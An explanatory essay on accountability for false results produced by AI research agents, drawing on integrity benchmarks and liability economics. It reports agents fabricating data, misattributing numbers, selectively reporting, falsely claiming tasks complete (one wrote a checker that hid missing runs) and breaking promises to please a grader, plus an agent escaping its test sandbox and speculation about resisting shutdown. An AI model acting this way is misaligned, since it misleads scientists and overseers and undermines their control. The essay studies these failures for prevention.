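# Who should answer for fabricated research by AI agents: the developer, the institution or the supervising scientist

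## Who can answer for a false result that an AI research agent produced?

An AI research agent is a system that plans and runs experiments or analyses and writes up the results with little human intervention. It combines a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with software called a scaffold or harness. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory and instructions, so that it can write code, run it, read the output and go on to the next step. Some of the papers that agents write report experiments that never took place, or numbers that the agent's own records contradict. Science has procedures for dealing with a human researcher who does this. When an agent does it, responsibility falls to the developer that trained the model, the institution that runs the agent, or the scientist who supervises it and signs the paper.

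### From task to paper

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, imagine a scientist in the near future who gave an agent a project two weeks ago. The agent planned the work, searched databases and the laboratory's old records, directed other agents and robots, analysed the data and drafted a paper. The scientist reads the draft, likes it, makes some revisions and tells the agent to send it to a preprint server and a journal. Parts of this are already happening. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, a computational biologist expects researchers to start their day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight.

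*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that gave nine agents fifteen papers from the physical and computational sciences, each with its code, its data and a written specification of a follow-up study. For each follow-up study, the agent submitted a new paper, the code behind it and execution logs, which record the agent's commands, code and outputs. One agent ran for a median of 19.5 hours per paper, and another took a median of 4,409 steps, so a supervisor is unlikely to read the full record. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the benchmark's integrity check.

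### The three parties

The developer decides what the model learns and which behaviour its training rewards, and it sees how the model performs in tests it runs itself. It seldom sees a particular laboratory's question, data or files. If it has released the model for anyone to download, it may never learn that the laboratory exists.

The deploying institution is the university, laboratory or firm that runs the agent on its own projects. It picks the model, sets the tools and permissions, and decides which records to keep and for how long. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to make a handful of agents misbehave. It makes a similar distinction between the model's provider, which shapes an agent through training and built-in constraints, and the agent's owner, who does so through instruction files, permissions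 and settings.

The supervising scientist sets the task, reviews the output and signs the paper. *AI and Responsible Authorship* (Pennock, 2024) describes signing as authorising the paper as a fair representation of the evidence. The scientist always sees the draft and can usually open the logs, but doesn't have to. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for the logs. In several cases Shapira and colleagues documented, agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

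One person or organization can fill more than one of these roles. A company that uses its own model for its own research is both developer and deploying institution, and an academic who runs a downloaded model on a home workstation is both institution and supervisor. There may also be a fourth party if the agent's scaffold comes from someone other than the model's developer. The people who write such a scaffold control what the model remembers and which instructions it rereads at every turn, but they neither trained the model nor run the laboratory. Most agents in *Into the Unknown* ran in a scaffold from the model's own developer, but the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had no public one, so Lee and colleagues used one from elsewhere. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that works with whatever model the user picks.

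### A running case

Suppose a university laboratory licenses a commercial model and sets it to improve a method for classifying images of cells. The agent first tries its new method on an easier set of images, where it scores 94.1 per cent, and then tests it on a standard set, where it scores 89.2. The draft paper gives 94.1 per cent as the result on the standard set. Nothing in the draft looks odd, and the supervising scientist reads it, tightens the introduction and signs. A group at another university then spends eight months and $150,000 building on the method, and cannot get it above 89 per cent.

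The slip is realistic. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced individual numbers in papers from *Into the Unknown* back to the agents' files. One paper claimed a fidelity (a measure of how closely a quantum state matches its target) of 0.9992 for its proposed method. The value was real, but it came from the baseline run that the paper was supposed to compare the method against.

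### Kinds of false result

The same 94.1 per cent could have gone wrong in several other ways.

| Kind | Meaning | How it would look in the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Making up data or results and recording or reporting them | The agent never ran the test and wrote in a plausible figure |
| Falsification | Changing or omitting data, or manipulating the procedure, so that the record misleads | The agent dropped the hardest images from the test set and kept quiet about it |
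| Misattribution | Reporting a number from the records as if it came from a different experiment, metric or run | The figure comes from the trial on the easier images |
| Selective reporting | Showing the favourable results and leaving out the rest | The agent trained thirty versions and reported only the best |
| Honest error | A mistake without intent to mislead | A bug in the scoring script counted some correct answers twice |

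Telling these apart requires records, and sometimes the records are not enough. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no source anywhere in the agents' files for six of the numbers they examined. They declined to class any of them as fabricated, because an agent may compute a value and fail to save it.

Selective reporting is harder to spot, since every number in the paper can be correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports a milder case. Anthropic's model Claude declined to lead with its most striking result because choosing the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if only chance were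 at work. In that case, thirty independent looks would have a 79 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.) Claude was right to hold back, but someone who read only the paper might never have learned about the thirty looks.

For human authors, the labels also depend on state of mind. A scientist who knowingly moves 94.1 from one row of a table to another has falsified a result, while one who misreads the table has made an honest error. Nobody can rely on what an agent says about its intentions, so an inquiry into the running case would ask what the supervising scientist knew and how much they had checked. The answers can be enough for a finding of misconduct even if the scientist did not intend to deceive. Resnik and colleagues point out that US federal rules allow such a finding for recklessness, meaning indifference to a known risk.

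### Ways of answering

"Responsible" can mean causally responsible or morally responsible, and the two are easy to confuse. Resnik and colleagues illustrate the difference with a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage and so is causally responsible. Moral responsibility also requires a capacity to act on moral choices and a duty in the matter, and the parent who failed to watch the child has both. A faulty fuel pump is likewise causally responsible for a car's loss of power, but drivers replace the pump without blaming it.

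Answering for a result covers at least six things, which need not fall on the same party. Someone has to correct the paper, through a notice to the journal or a retraction. Someone should explain to the other group how 94.1 got into the table, which requires access to the logs. Reputations may suffer without any formal decision, if colleagues trust the scientist's next paper less or other laboratories drop the model. A misconduct finding requires an institution to formally investigate a named person, who may lose funding or a job. Compensation means paying the other group some or all of its $150,000, which requires money and a legal duty to pay, though not always fault. Anyone can assign moral blame, but it is fair only towards someone who could have understood the duty and acted on it.

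In practice, someone can be responsible in one of these ways but not the others. The university could compensate the other group without finding anyone guilty. The scientist owes the journal a correction even if any careful colleague would also have missed the false number.

### Why the agent cannot answer

An agent can help with the first two, but the other four cannot be applied to it. It can rerun the test, draft the correction and explain what went wrong, although its explanation is open to some suspicion because a model's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer.

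*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains why. An institution that gives authority to a human operator relies on the operator's good character and also on fear of the consequences. The operator knows in advance that they may lose a job or professional standing if they misuse the authority, and this influences their decision. An agent has no career, licence or savings to lose. The penalties for what it does fall on the people and organisations around it, after it has acted. The paper calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry".

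In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, an agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took about 17,600 actions over several days, without a human directing each one. But OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced exploits, weakened its refusals, and relied on containment that failed. In DeBardeleben's view, saying that the model "went rogue" puts the accountability in the wrong place.

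Developers can retrain a model or switch it off, but DeBardeleben counts these as repairs rather than punishments. They may improve the next paper, but they put no pressure on the agent when it wrote down 94.1, because it had no future of its own at stake. The distinction between repair and punishment is perhaps less sharp than this suggests, since training that penalises false reports does shape what a model later writes, somewhat as fear of dismissal shapes what an employee does. But the developer chooses the penalty and bears its cost, which raises the question of what reason the developer has to impose it.

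Later systems might care about their own survival or reputation, and threats could then influence them. DeBardeleben accepts this in principle but doubts that it would make anyone safer, since such a system might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority. In the running case, an agent with a reputation to protect would have a motive to hide the 89.2.

Giving AI agents legal status would not change much. Resnik and colleagues expect companies that sell or use agents to look for ways to avoid liability, and the law could in theory make agents legal persons, as it did with corporations. But an agent would need money to compensate anyone, so whoever funded it would be the one paying.

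### The responsibility gap

If the agent cannot answer for a false result, there may be no human who fairly can. Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that people hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they expect them to know what the machine will do. But neither can predict, even in principle, how a machine that learns will behave. Matthias concluded that neither is responsible, so society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which no one answers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to today's agents, since developers, deployers and users all lack complete control over them.

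*Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (Hosseini, Murad and Resnik, 2026) describes another way a responsibility gap can arise in science. Researchers who rely too heavily on agents may "fall asleep at the wheel", like drivers who trust a car's assistance system. If they lacked training, did not know the agent's limits or could not follow its results, they would not be fully responsible for the errors, and neither would anyone else.

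Matthias's argument is the weaker of the two for research because it depends on prediction. The supervising scientist did not have to predict a false number to catch it, and had only to compare the table with the results file before signing. The argument that people cannot check the work is more serious, but sometimes the only obstacle is confusion about whose job the check is. *Agon* (2026) describes a research system with separate agents as scientist, auditor, reviewer and writer. Each left the check to another, and an error got through that anyone could have caught by opening the metrics files and comparing the numbers with the stated threshold.

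People create that kind of gap, and they can close it. Johnson (2014) replies to Matthias in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that whether anyone answers for a machine depends on the arrangements people choose, not on the machine's complexity. Hosseini and colleagues propose such an arrangement for laboratories, which would name the people responsible for each AI system in advance and perhaps appoint an "AI guarantor" to answer for the integrity of whatever the agent contributed. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) goes further and holds that most questions of liability would fit naturally into current practice, given that agents work inside established institutions and under oversight.

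The reply rebuts the claim that nobody *can* be made to answer, but it does less to help the person given that responsibility. *Agentic Economies* itself concedes that more output from agents will need more human experts to oversee it. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes how, without those experts, the reviewer stays formally in charge but can no longer examine the work in practice. It cites the health insurer Cigna, where company physicians reportedly denied claims in batches at an average of 1.2 seconds each. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, likewise warns against keeping a human only "ceremonially 'in the loop'".

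Making a person or body answer for false results prevents them only if that person or body has both a reason and the means to prevent them. The scientist in the running case had a reputation at stake and could have opened the file. The university held the logs and could have insisted on a check before submission, though it may have had little to lose. The developer could have trained the model to report its sources more faithfully, but it never saw the table.

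## Where do false results arise, and who could stop them?

A party can prevent false results only at the points in the work that it controls. For a research agent, these are the training of the model, the scaffold and tools around it, the task instructions, the run, the write-up and the human review. A change at any of them might have kept the wrong figure of 94.1 per cent out of the cell-imaging paper. The best evidence on how much each point matters comes from experiments in which researchers changed one thing and counted the false results again, but such experiments exist for only some of the points.

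### The Into the Unknown results

*Into the Unknown* (October 2026) is the fullest record of what goes wrong in papers written by AI agents. Lee and colleagues asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The fifteen problems include simulating plasma on a quantum chip and testing how people perceive differences in colour. About half have no score to beat. For instance, the agent may have to find where a theory stops predicting what a simulation does, and work out which experiment would show this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 drafted the task specifications and marking criteria, and the scientists then made 112 edits to them.

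Besides the original paper and its files, each agent had a powerful computer, internet access and unlimited time. When an agent stopped, the software restarted it and had it check its own work, for up to five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra then judged every paper four times on three conditions. Integrity covers matters such as whether the reported numbers trace to the logs, completeness covers the files the agent had to hand in, and sufficiency covers the standard the scientist had set. A paper met a condition only if it satisfied every criterion under it. Of the 135 papers, 21 met the integrity condition, only one, by GPT-6-Astra, met both integrity and completeness, and none met all three.

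| Model | Scaffold | Papers passing the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity criteria passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | OpenAI's | 11 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | OpenAI's | 6 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's | 4 | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's | 0 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's | 0 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's | 0 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek's | 0 | 65% |
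| Kimi K3 | Kimi's own | 0 | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 | A third party's | 0 | 54% |

The most common fault, in 90 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and its code or protocol. In 85 papers, the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work that the agent had not done. Many papers had several of these faults. Crude faking was rare, and only two papers presented numbers typed into the code as if the code had computed them.

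The split between models remains under a more lenient standard than all-or-nothing marking, which is harsh because a paper fails if it misses one criterion. If a paper had to meet only 90 per cent of the integrity criteria to pass, GPT-6-Astra would pass on thirteen papers, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on nine each, and the other six models still on none.

### Training

Only the developer controls training. On the same problems and under the same rules, one model had eleven passes and another had none, which suggests that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal. But the models ran in different scaffolds, which might account for the gap, and the judge was one of the models being tested.

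Scaffolds can't explain all of the differences in results. The four Claude models shared one scaffold, but Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a pass on four papers and met 90 per cent of the criteria, while the other three achieved no passes. OpenAI's two models also shared a scaffold, and the newer one achieved a pass on eleven papers, compared with six for the older one. In both comparisons, the main difference was the model, which the developer had changed.

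The judge is a harder problem, because language models can recognise and favour their own output. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade thirty of the papers, it ranked the groups of developers in the same order but passed twice as many papers. Lee and colleagues also had scientists read some of the papers without knowing which agent wrote them. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' points on whether a paper had met its research goal. This is reassuring about the judge's grasp of the science, but the scientists were not asked to compare numbers with logs.

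Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, removed both objections. They ran seven models in the same minimal scaffold, with the same tools and standing instructions, and marked the results by hand. Each of their 33 scenarios makes honest completion impossible, so the only right answer is to stop and say so. In one, the agent has to report on the condition of industrial machines from a sensor file that contains nine column names and no data. Claude said it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave vibration and temperature readings for machines not in the file, and issued a maintenance schedule.

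That was Claude's only outright failure in the 33 scenarios. GPT failed 2, DeepSeek 3, Gemini 5, Qwen 6, GLM 7 and Kimi 12. The gap between Claude and Kimi is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between one failure and three is too small to mean much. Of all 231 runs, 15.6 per cent ended in outright misconduct, or 34.2 per cent counting reports that were unsound in some lesser way. The models date from around the start of 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. The authors marked the runs themselves and did not measure how well they agreed with one another. Still, the differences between models are large, and they appeared with the same scaffold throughout and no AI judge.

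Greater capability must be part of why the better models make fewer mistakes, but honesty does not follow capability closely. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5 met 67 per cent of the criteria on the scientific task and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 52 per cent, yet DeepSeek did slightly better on integrity. Yang and colleagues likewise found DeepSeek close to Claude despite its lower scores on standard tests of ability.

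These differences might come from what training rewards. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader cannot distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished, it rewards both. The model may then learn gaming, which means scoring well without doing the work the score is meant to measure.

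Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether such training makes a model follow its grader's preferences. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a capable model that reads them in its instructions may recognise a test. Each copy then received a coding task that it could complete only with a certain editing tool, which it had to promise a supervisor never to use.

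The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9 per cent of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. In one transcript, the late version reasoned that the grader would run tests and that an honest refusal would fail them, so it should make the promise and break it. In a second scenario, closer to research fraud, the model was under pressure to falsify figures in a report to regulators. The gap between the two copies again widened with training.

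Højmark and colleagues also checked that the later version had not just become better at absorbing documents about anyone's wishes. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against one another in pairs over harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four stages of the run, the model increasingly favoured the grader, but its choices among the other three changed little.

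This is partly encouraging for the developer, because rewarding an honest "I could not finish this" should produce more such answers, as the 9 per cent suggests. But a model that keeps its word because it expects a reward may behave differently in a laboratory where nobody is grading. The figures also come from unfinished versions without the safety training that released models receive, so they are weak evidence of how often a commercial agent would lie.

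A developer can encourage a bad habit without rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a toy model that a trait spreads if it often accompanies high scores, even though the scoring ignores it. A habit of filling every cell of a results table could plausibly spread this way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a behaviour spreads. Suppose the behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts, and those attempts score Ā above the average for their group. Each batch of training then adds κη·π·Ā to the behaviour's log-weight, where κη is a constant of the training recipe. If the grader marks the behaviour down, Ā is negative and the behaviour fades. In the Beam model's training, changes to the reward suppressed misbehaviour about as predicted.

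So a developer can use training to reduce the behaviour, provided that its grader can detect it. The grader would have to check the logs to catch a number that came from a different run. None of these training experiments counted false results in scientific papers, and the case that training causes them rests on similar behaviour in other settings.

### The scaffold and its tools

The scaffold's maker, often the developer, shares control here with the institution that chooses and configures it.

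*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found a fault in the scaffolds themselves. The Carnegie Mellon University study examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a machine-learning task from idea to finished paper. Both systems try several experiments and pick one to develop or report. They should not pick by results on the test data, because the best of many test scores is partly luck. Test data are meant for checking a finished method once.

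The researchers collected twenty projects, each with five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score. A sound selection step would have kept choosing the same candidate. Agent Laboratory chose it in 78.5 per cent of trials before the reversal and 43.5 per cent afterwards, while The AI Scientist v2's rate fell from 82 to 31.5 per cent. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the candidate that originally ranked last before the reversal, but picked it 49 per cent of the time afterwards.

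The cause is a design decision to have the scaffold show test scores to the step that makes the choice. The scaffold's maker could hide the scores without changing the model. Luo and colleagues did not try this fix, but their swap in effect tested how much the scores matter.

Tools also have a large effect on how often models fabricate. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) gave models tools that failed in various ways and counted how often the models made up the missing value. When the tool returned an error, such as a timeout, they made up a value in at most 1.2 per cent of cases. They did so much more often when the tool reported success but returned nothing usable. The rate was highest, at up to 46.5 per cent, when a permission rule had blanked out the value. These were fairly small models on everyday tasks, but an institution can easily make its tools report their failures.

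A scaffold can also block an agent from reporting success without verification. *Goal-Autopilot* (2026) describes one that cut fabricated successes from 25.05 to 0.95 per cent on the same set of tasks, although the tests used older models and work other than research papers.

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of an ordinary scaffold matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites three models whose success on one coding benchmark differed by 34 to 48 percentage points between two scaffolds. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found a much smaller effect when it ran four models in three alternative scaffolds. Between 67 and 90 per cent of its chains of coding tasks had the same outcome, and no scaffold raised any model's pass rate. Both results concern skill. On safety, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of 62,808 runs in which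 scaffolds made little difference when the test format stayed the same.

These findings are compatible if a scaffold's effect on honesty depends on its particular features. Swapping one general-purpose scaffold for another may make little difference, while using one with a built-in check on claims may help a lot. If so, it is also less likely that scaffolds alone produced the gaps in *Into the Unknown*.

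### Task instructions

The supervising scientist writes the task. Standing instructions, which the model reads before any task, come from the institution or the scaffold's maker.

Every agent in *Into the Unknown* received a specification in advance that required each number in its paper to trace to an entry in the logs and stated the other conditions behind the integrity criteria. Since 114 of the 135 papers failed anyway, an instruction alone is weak protection. The rule may have prevented some false results, but how many is uncertain because Lee and colleagues ran no agents without it.

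Instructions can make agents less likely to disclose that they have invented data. Yang and colleagues normally gave their agents a prompt that forbade them to stop, ask for clarification or report failure before the report was complete. For the three scenarios with missing data, they ran all seven models three times per scenario with this pressure and three times without it, for 63 runs in each condition. Removing the pressure cut undisclosed fabrication from 13 runs to 2, but the number of reports completed with synthetic data barely changed, from 36 to 35.

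(The paper also states that every model invented data in all three scenarios. Its own counts don't support that, and the comparison between the two prompts is the firmer finding.)

If an agent admits a problem, a supervising scientist who reads the admission can discard the result. But Yang and colleagues found that agents often admitted a problem in the limitations section without changing the findings or recommendations.

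*Fabrication After Tool Failure* supports the same conclusion. Compared with neutral wording, a prompt like those companies use in deployed products raised fabrication by 6 to 17 percentage points in three models. An instruction to verify lowered it in all three, though the drop in one was small enough to be chance.

Wording that has nothing to do with honesty can also bias a paper's results. Luo and colleagues had The AI Scientist v2 choose from twenty datasets of varying difficulty. When the task gave the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18 to 47 per cent. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were. When the task offered two equally good measures of accuracy, their order determined whether it reported one or both. A scientist might add previous scores just to be helpful, without knowing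 that this would make the results look better.

### The run

Once a run starts, the agent usually works alone. The deploying institution controls how long it may work and whether anything checks it along the way.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to see what went wrong. In 58, the agent judged its own work too leniently, treating a limited check as proof that everything was in order. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but carried on or merely noted the shortfall. In 21, it cut down the task without permission. Claude Fable 5, for example, had planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script covered them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked for missing experiments against the launch script's list, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started. The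 agent relied on this program in every later review.

More time would not have helped the agents. Lee and colleagues found no link between how long a given agent's run lasted and the share of integrity criteria it met (the association was −0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way). Slower agents did worse than faster ones, and GPT-6-Astra, the most honest of the nine, was also the quickest, with a median run of 1.3 hours. Repeated rounds of self-review did not bring most agents up to standard either. A check by something other than the agent might do so, but the benchmark did not include one.

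Some problems in the run would be easy to detect from outside. To test whether agents cheat with test data, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples, so an honest method should not score much above 80 or 70 per cent. In four of twenty runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97 and 100 per cent. It had used only part of the dataset it was given or made up a new one, rather than peeking at the test data, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its twenty runs and disclosed neither. An institution that logged which files the agent's code opened, and how many examples it read from them, would have a good chance of noticing.

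Nobody can catch a false number later without logs and other good records, though these records do not prevent one. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked files or records that the specification required, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that 83 per cent release their code but only 38 per cent release their traces and random seeds, which fix a program's random choices so that someone else can repeat the run exactly.

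### The write-up

The error in the running case, a misattribution, arose at this stage. That seems usual, since Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that about four in five unsupported numbers in their sample were misattributions.

*Beyond the Text* (2026) explains how false statements can arise without deceit. An agent revises its manuscript, code and settings many times, so a sentence that was true of an earlier version may not be true of the last one. This happens to people too, but an agent can make many more revisions before anyone else looks at the draft.

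The institution or the scaffold's maker could require a script to copy each number from the results file into the paper, as agents already do for some of their numbers. This would prevent figures that the agent typed from memory or never updated, but it would not help if the script pointed to the easier set of images. Catching that error requires comparing the claim with its source. *Beyond the Text* describes a program that checks papers against their code, though a paper that passes this check may still report a bad experiment.

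No study has directly tested either measure by comparing agent-written papers produced with and without it. The closest evidence is the drop in fabricated successes in *Goal-Autopilot*, which shows that a check at the moment of reporting can work.

### Human review

The flaws a supervising scientist can catch by reading depend on the material available, and Luo and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They assembled 200 research projects for each of four flaws: choosing unrepresentative benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing measures of success, and reporting only the best results. Half of each set had the flaw, and an AI auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, tried to identify which projects did.

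The auditor was right 51.4 per cent of the time with the paper alone, barely better than chance, and 74.0 per cent of the time when it also had the logs and code. Its accuracy rose from 45.5 to 80 per cent for leaked test data and from 53.5 to 70 per cent for selective reporting. The auditor saw the same papers in both conditions, so the improvement came from the logs and code.

The auditor did better with logs and code, catching 78.3 per cent of the flawed projects, but it also flagged 30 per cent of the sound ones. If ten papers in a hundred were flawed, it would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag 27 others, and the supervising scientist would have to check all 35 or so to tell them apart. False alarms matter less if most papers are flawed, as in *Into the Unknown*.

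These rates may not apply to human reviewers. Luo and colleagues tested none, and an expert who could read the logs might do much better than a small 2025 model. They also planted some of the flaws by hand, because the two systems seldom or never produced them unprompted, and planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. But a careful human who sees only the paper has the same basic difficulty, as in the cell-imaging case.

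The people who build these systems rely on this last check. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* quotes Samuel Schmidgall, a co-developer of Agent Laboratory, who says such systems already carry plenty of disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, a co-author of The AI Scientist v2, says his group does not advocate publishing the output as it stands. This advice is sensible, but a disclaimer does not give the scientist the logs or the time to read them. The institution largely decides whether the scientist gets either, so it shares control of the review with the person who signs.

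| Control point | Party in control | Evidence that a change there alters the rate of false results | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | In one scaffold, Yang and colleagues found 1 to 12 failures in 33 scenarios, depending on the model. Højmark and colleagues moved promise-breaking between 9% and 87% by changing what a model had learned about its grader. | Strong that models differ; moderate that rewards in training are the reason |
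| Scaffold and tools | Scaffold's maker, often the developer; the institution chooses and configures | *Goal-Autopilot* cut fabricated successes from 25.05% to 0.95%. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, models rarely invented values when tools reported their errors. | Moderate: large effects, mostly outside research papers |
| Task instructions | Supervising scientist for the task; institution or scaffold's maker for standing instructions | Yang and colleagues saw undisclosed fabrication fall from 13 to 2 runs in 63 without pressure to finish. In *Into the Unknown*, 114 of 135 papers failed despite a rule on traceable numbers. | Moderate that pressure does harm; weak that a rule prevents much |
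| The run | Institution | Lee and colleagues found no benefit from longer runs and frequent failures of self-checking. | Weak: no test of an outside check |
| The write-up | Institution and scaffold's maker | *Beyond the Text* describes how text and code drift apart and a way to detect it. | Weak: no comparison of papers with and without a check |
| Human review | Supervising scientist, with records that the institution keeps | Luo and colleagues raised detection from 51.4% to 74.0% by adding logs and code. | Moderate: an AI auditor, with some planted flaws |

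## When does making someone answer change what they do?

The developer, the deploying institution and the supervising scientist can each prevent some false results, but doing so takes money or time. How much they devote to prevention will depend partly on how much a false result would hurt them. Economists and legal scholars have studied this problem since about 1970, mostly with car crashes, pollution and faulty products in mind. Much of their reasoning also applies to research papers.

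### The precaution formula

A party that spends x on care still causes an accident with some probability p(x), which falls as x rises. If the accident does harm h, the expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, defines the best level of care as the one that makes this sum smallest. Often the choice is only whether to take one particular precaution, which costs x and lowers the probability from p to p′. It is worth taking if

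x < (p − p′)h

The party making the choice may see it differently, because it pays for the precaution while the harm falls on someone else. It bears only the sanction, S, which may be damages, a lost grant or a worse reputation. It bears even that only if somebody catches the false result, which happens with probability q. A party that cares only about its own costs takes the precaution if

x < q(p − p′)S

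The right-hand side is the fall in the party's expected sanction. If every false result is discovered and the sanction equals the harm, the two conditions are identical. If few are discovered, the party may reject a precaution whose benefits to society far outweigh its burdens.

The numbers in this example are invented. A false result does $100,000 of harm, and 20 per cent of projects produce one if nobody takes precautions, so the expected harm is $20,000 per project. One false result in ten is caught, and whoever has to answer for it pays $100,000, however careful they were. Each party can take one precaution.

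| Party | Precaution | Cost per project | False results that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A training fix | $200 | 50% |
| Institution | Logging and automatic tracing of numbers | $500 | 40% |
| Scientist | A full manual check | $4,000 | 50% |

Suppose only the scientist answers. Without a check, the scientist's expected sanction is 0.1 × 0.2 × $100,000, or $2,000 per project. The check would halve this, saving $1,000, but it costs $4,000, so the scientist signs without it. The developer and the institution have nothing at stake, so they do nothing either. The total cost stays at $20,000, although the check would have prevented $10,000 of harm.

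If only the developer answers, the fix also saves $1,000 in expected sanctions, but it costs just $200. The developer makes the fix, the expected harm falls to $10,000, and the total cost is $10,200. If only the institution answers, tracing costs $500 and cuts its expected sanction by 60 per cent, saving $1,200. The expected harm falls to $8,000 and the total cost to $8,500.

The formula leaves out any wish to be right for its own sake. Shavell similarly argues that people drive carefully mainly because they fear injury or criminal charges, so the threat of a lawsuit may add little. In the example, a scientist who would pay more than $30,000 to avoid having signed a false result would do the check, because lowering the chance of a false result by ten percentage points would be worth over $3,000 to them, on top of the $1,000 saved in sanctions. Many scientists probably feel that strongly about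 a paper they wrote themselves, but they may feel less strongly about the fifth paper an agent has drafted for them that month.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. In the example, the developer's precaution is the cheapest, but the institution is the better choice because its precaution costs $300 more and prevents another $2,000 of harm.

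As Shavell points out, the idea assumes that either party can prevent the accident alone, so only one of them should act. None of the three parties in the example can do that. The cheapest outcome requires both the fix and the tracing, which together reduce the share of projects with a false result from 20 to 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4). Expected harm is then $4,000 and the precautions cost $700, for a total of $4,700. Adding the manual check would cost $4,000 and prevent only another $2,000 of harm.

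Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that when nobody is sure who the cheapest avoider is, the second-best rule is to place the cost on whoever can most cheaply induce the right party to act. The institution fits this description well because it already has a contract with the developer. Once it traces its numbers, its expected sanction is $800. Paying the developer $200 for the fix would halve that, so the institution pays, and the total cost falls from $8,500 to $4,700.

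If bargaining cost nothing, it would hardly matter who was initially held responsible. A scientist who faced the whole $2,000 could reduce it to $400 by paying the developer and the institution $700 between them. In practice, one academic can't commission a change to a commercial model or to the university's computer systems. A university that licenses the model for hundreds of projects has a better chance.

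The university would also need to know whether the fix works. In Shavell's analysis, when customers know the average risk of a type of product but cannot compare one firm's product with another's, a firm that faces no liability spends nothing on safety, because it could not charge more for a safer product. Tests that compare models' honesty, such as *Into the Unknown* and *SciIntegrity-Bench*, would help universities decide what to pay for.

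### Strict liability and negligence

The discussion so far applies to strict liability, under which the party who answers must pay even after taking every precaution. Under a negligence rule, that party would pay only if it had taken less care than it should have.

If every false result comes to light, strict liability and negligence both lead to the right amount of care, a finding that Shavell credits to Brown (1973). Under strict liability, the party pays for both the care and the harm, so its costs are the same as society's. Under negligence, it doesn't have to pay for the harm if it takes the required care, and taking less care would cost it more.

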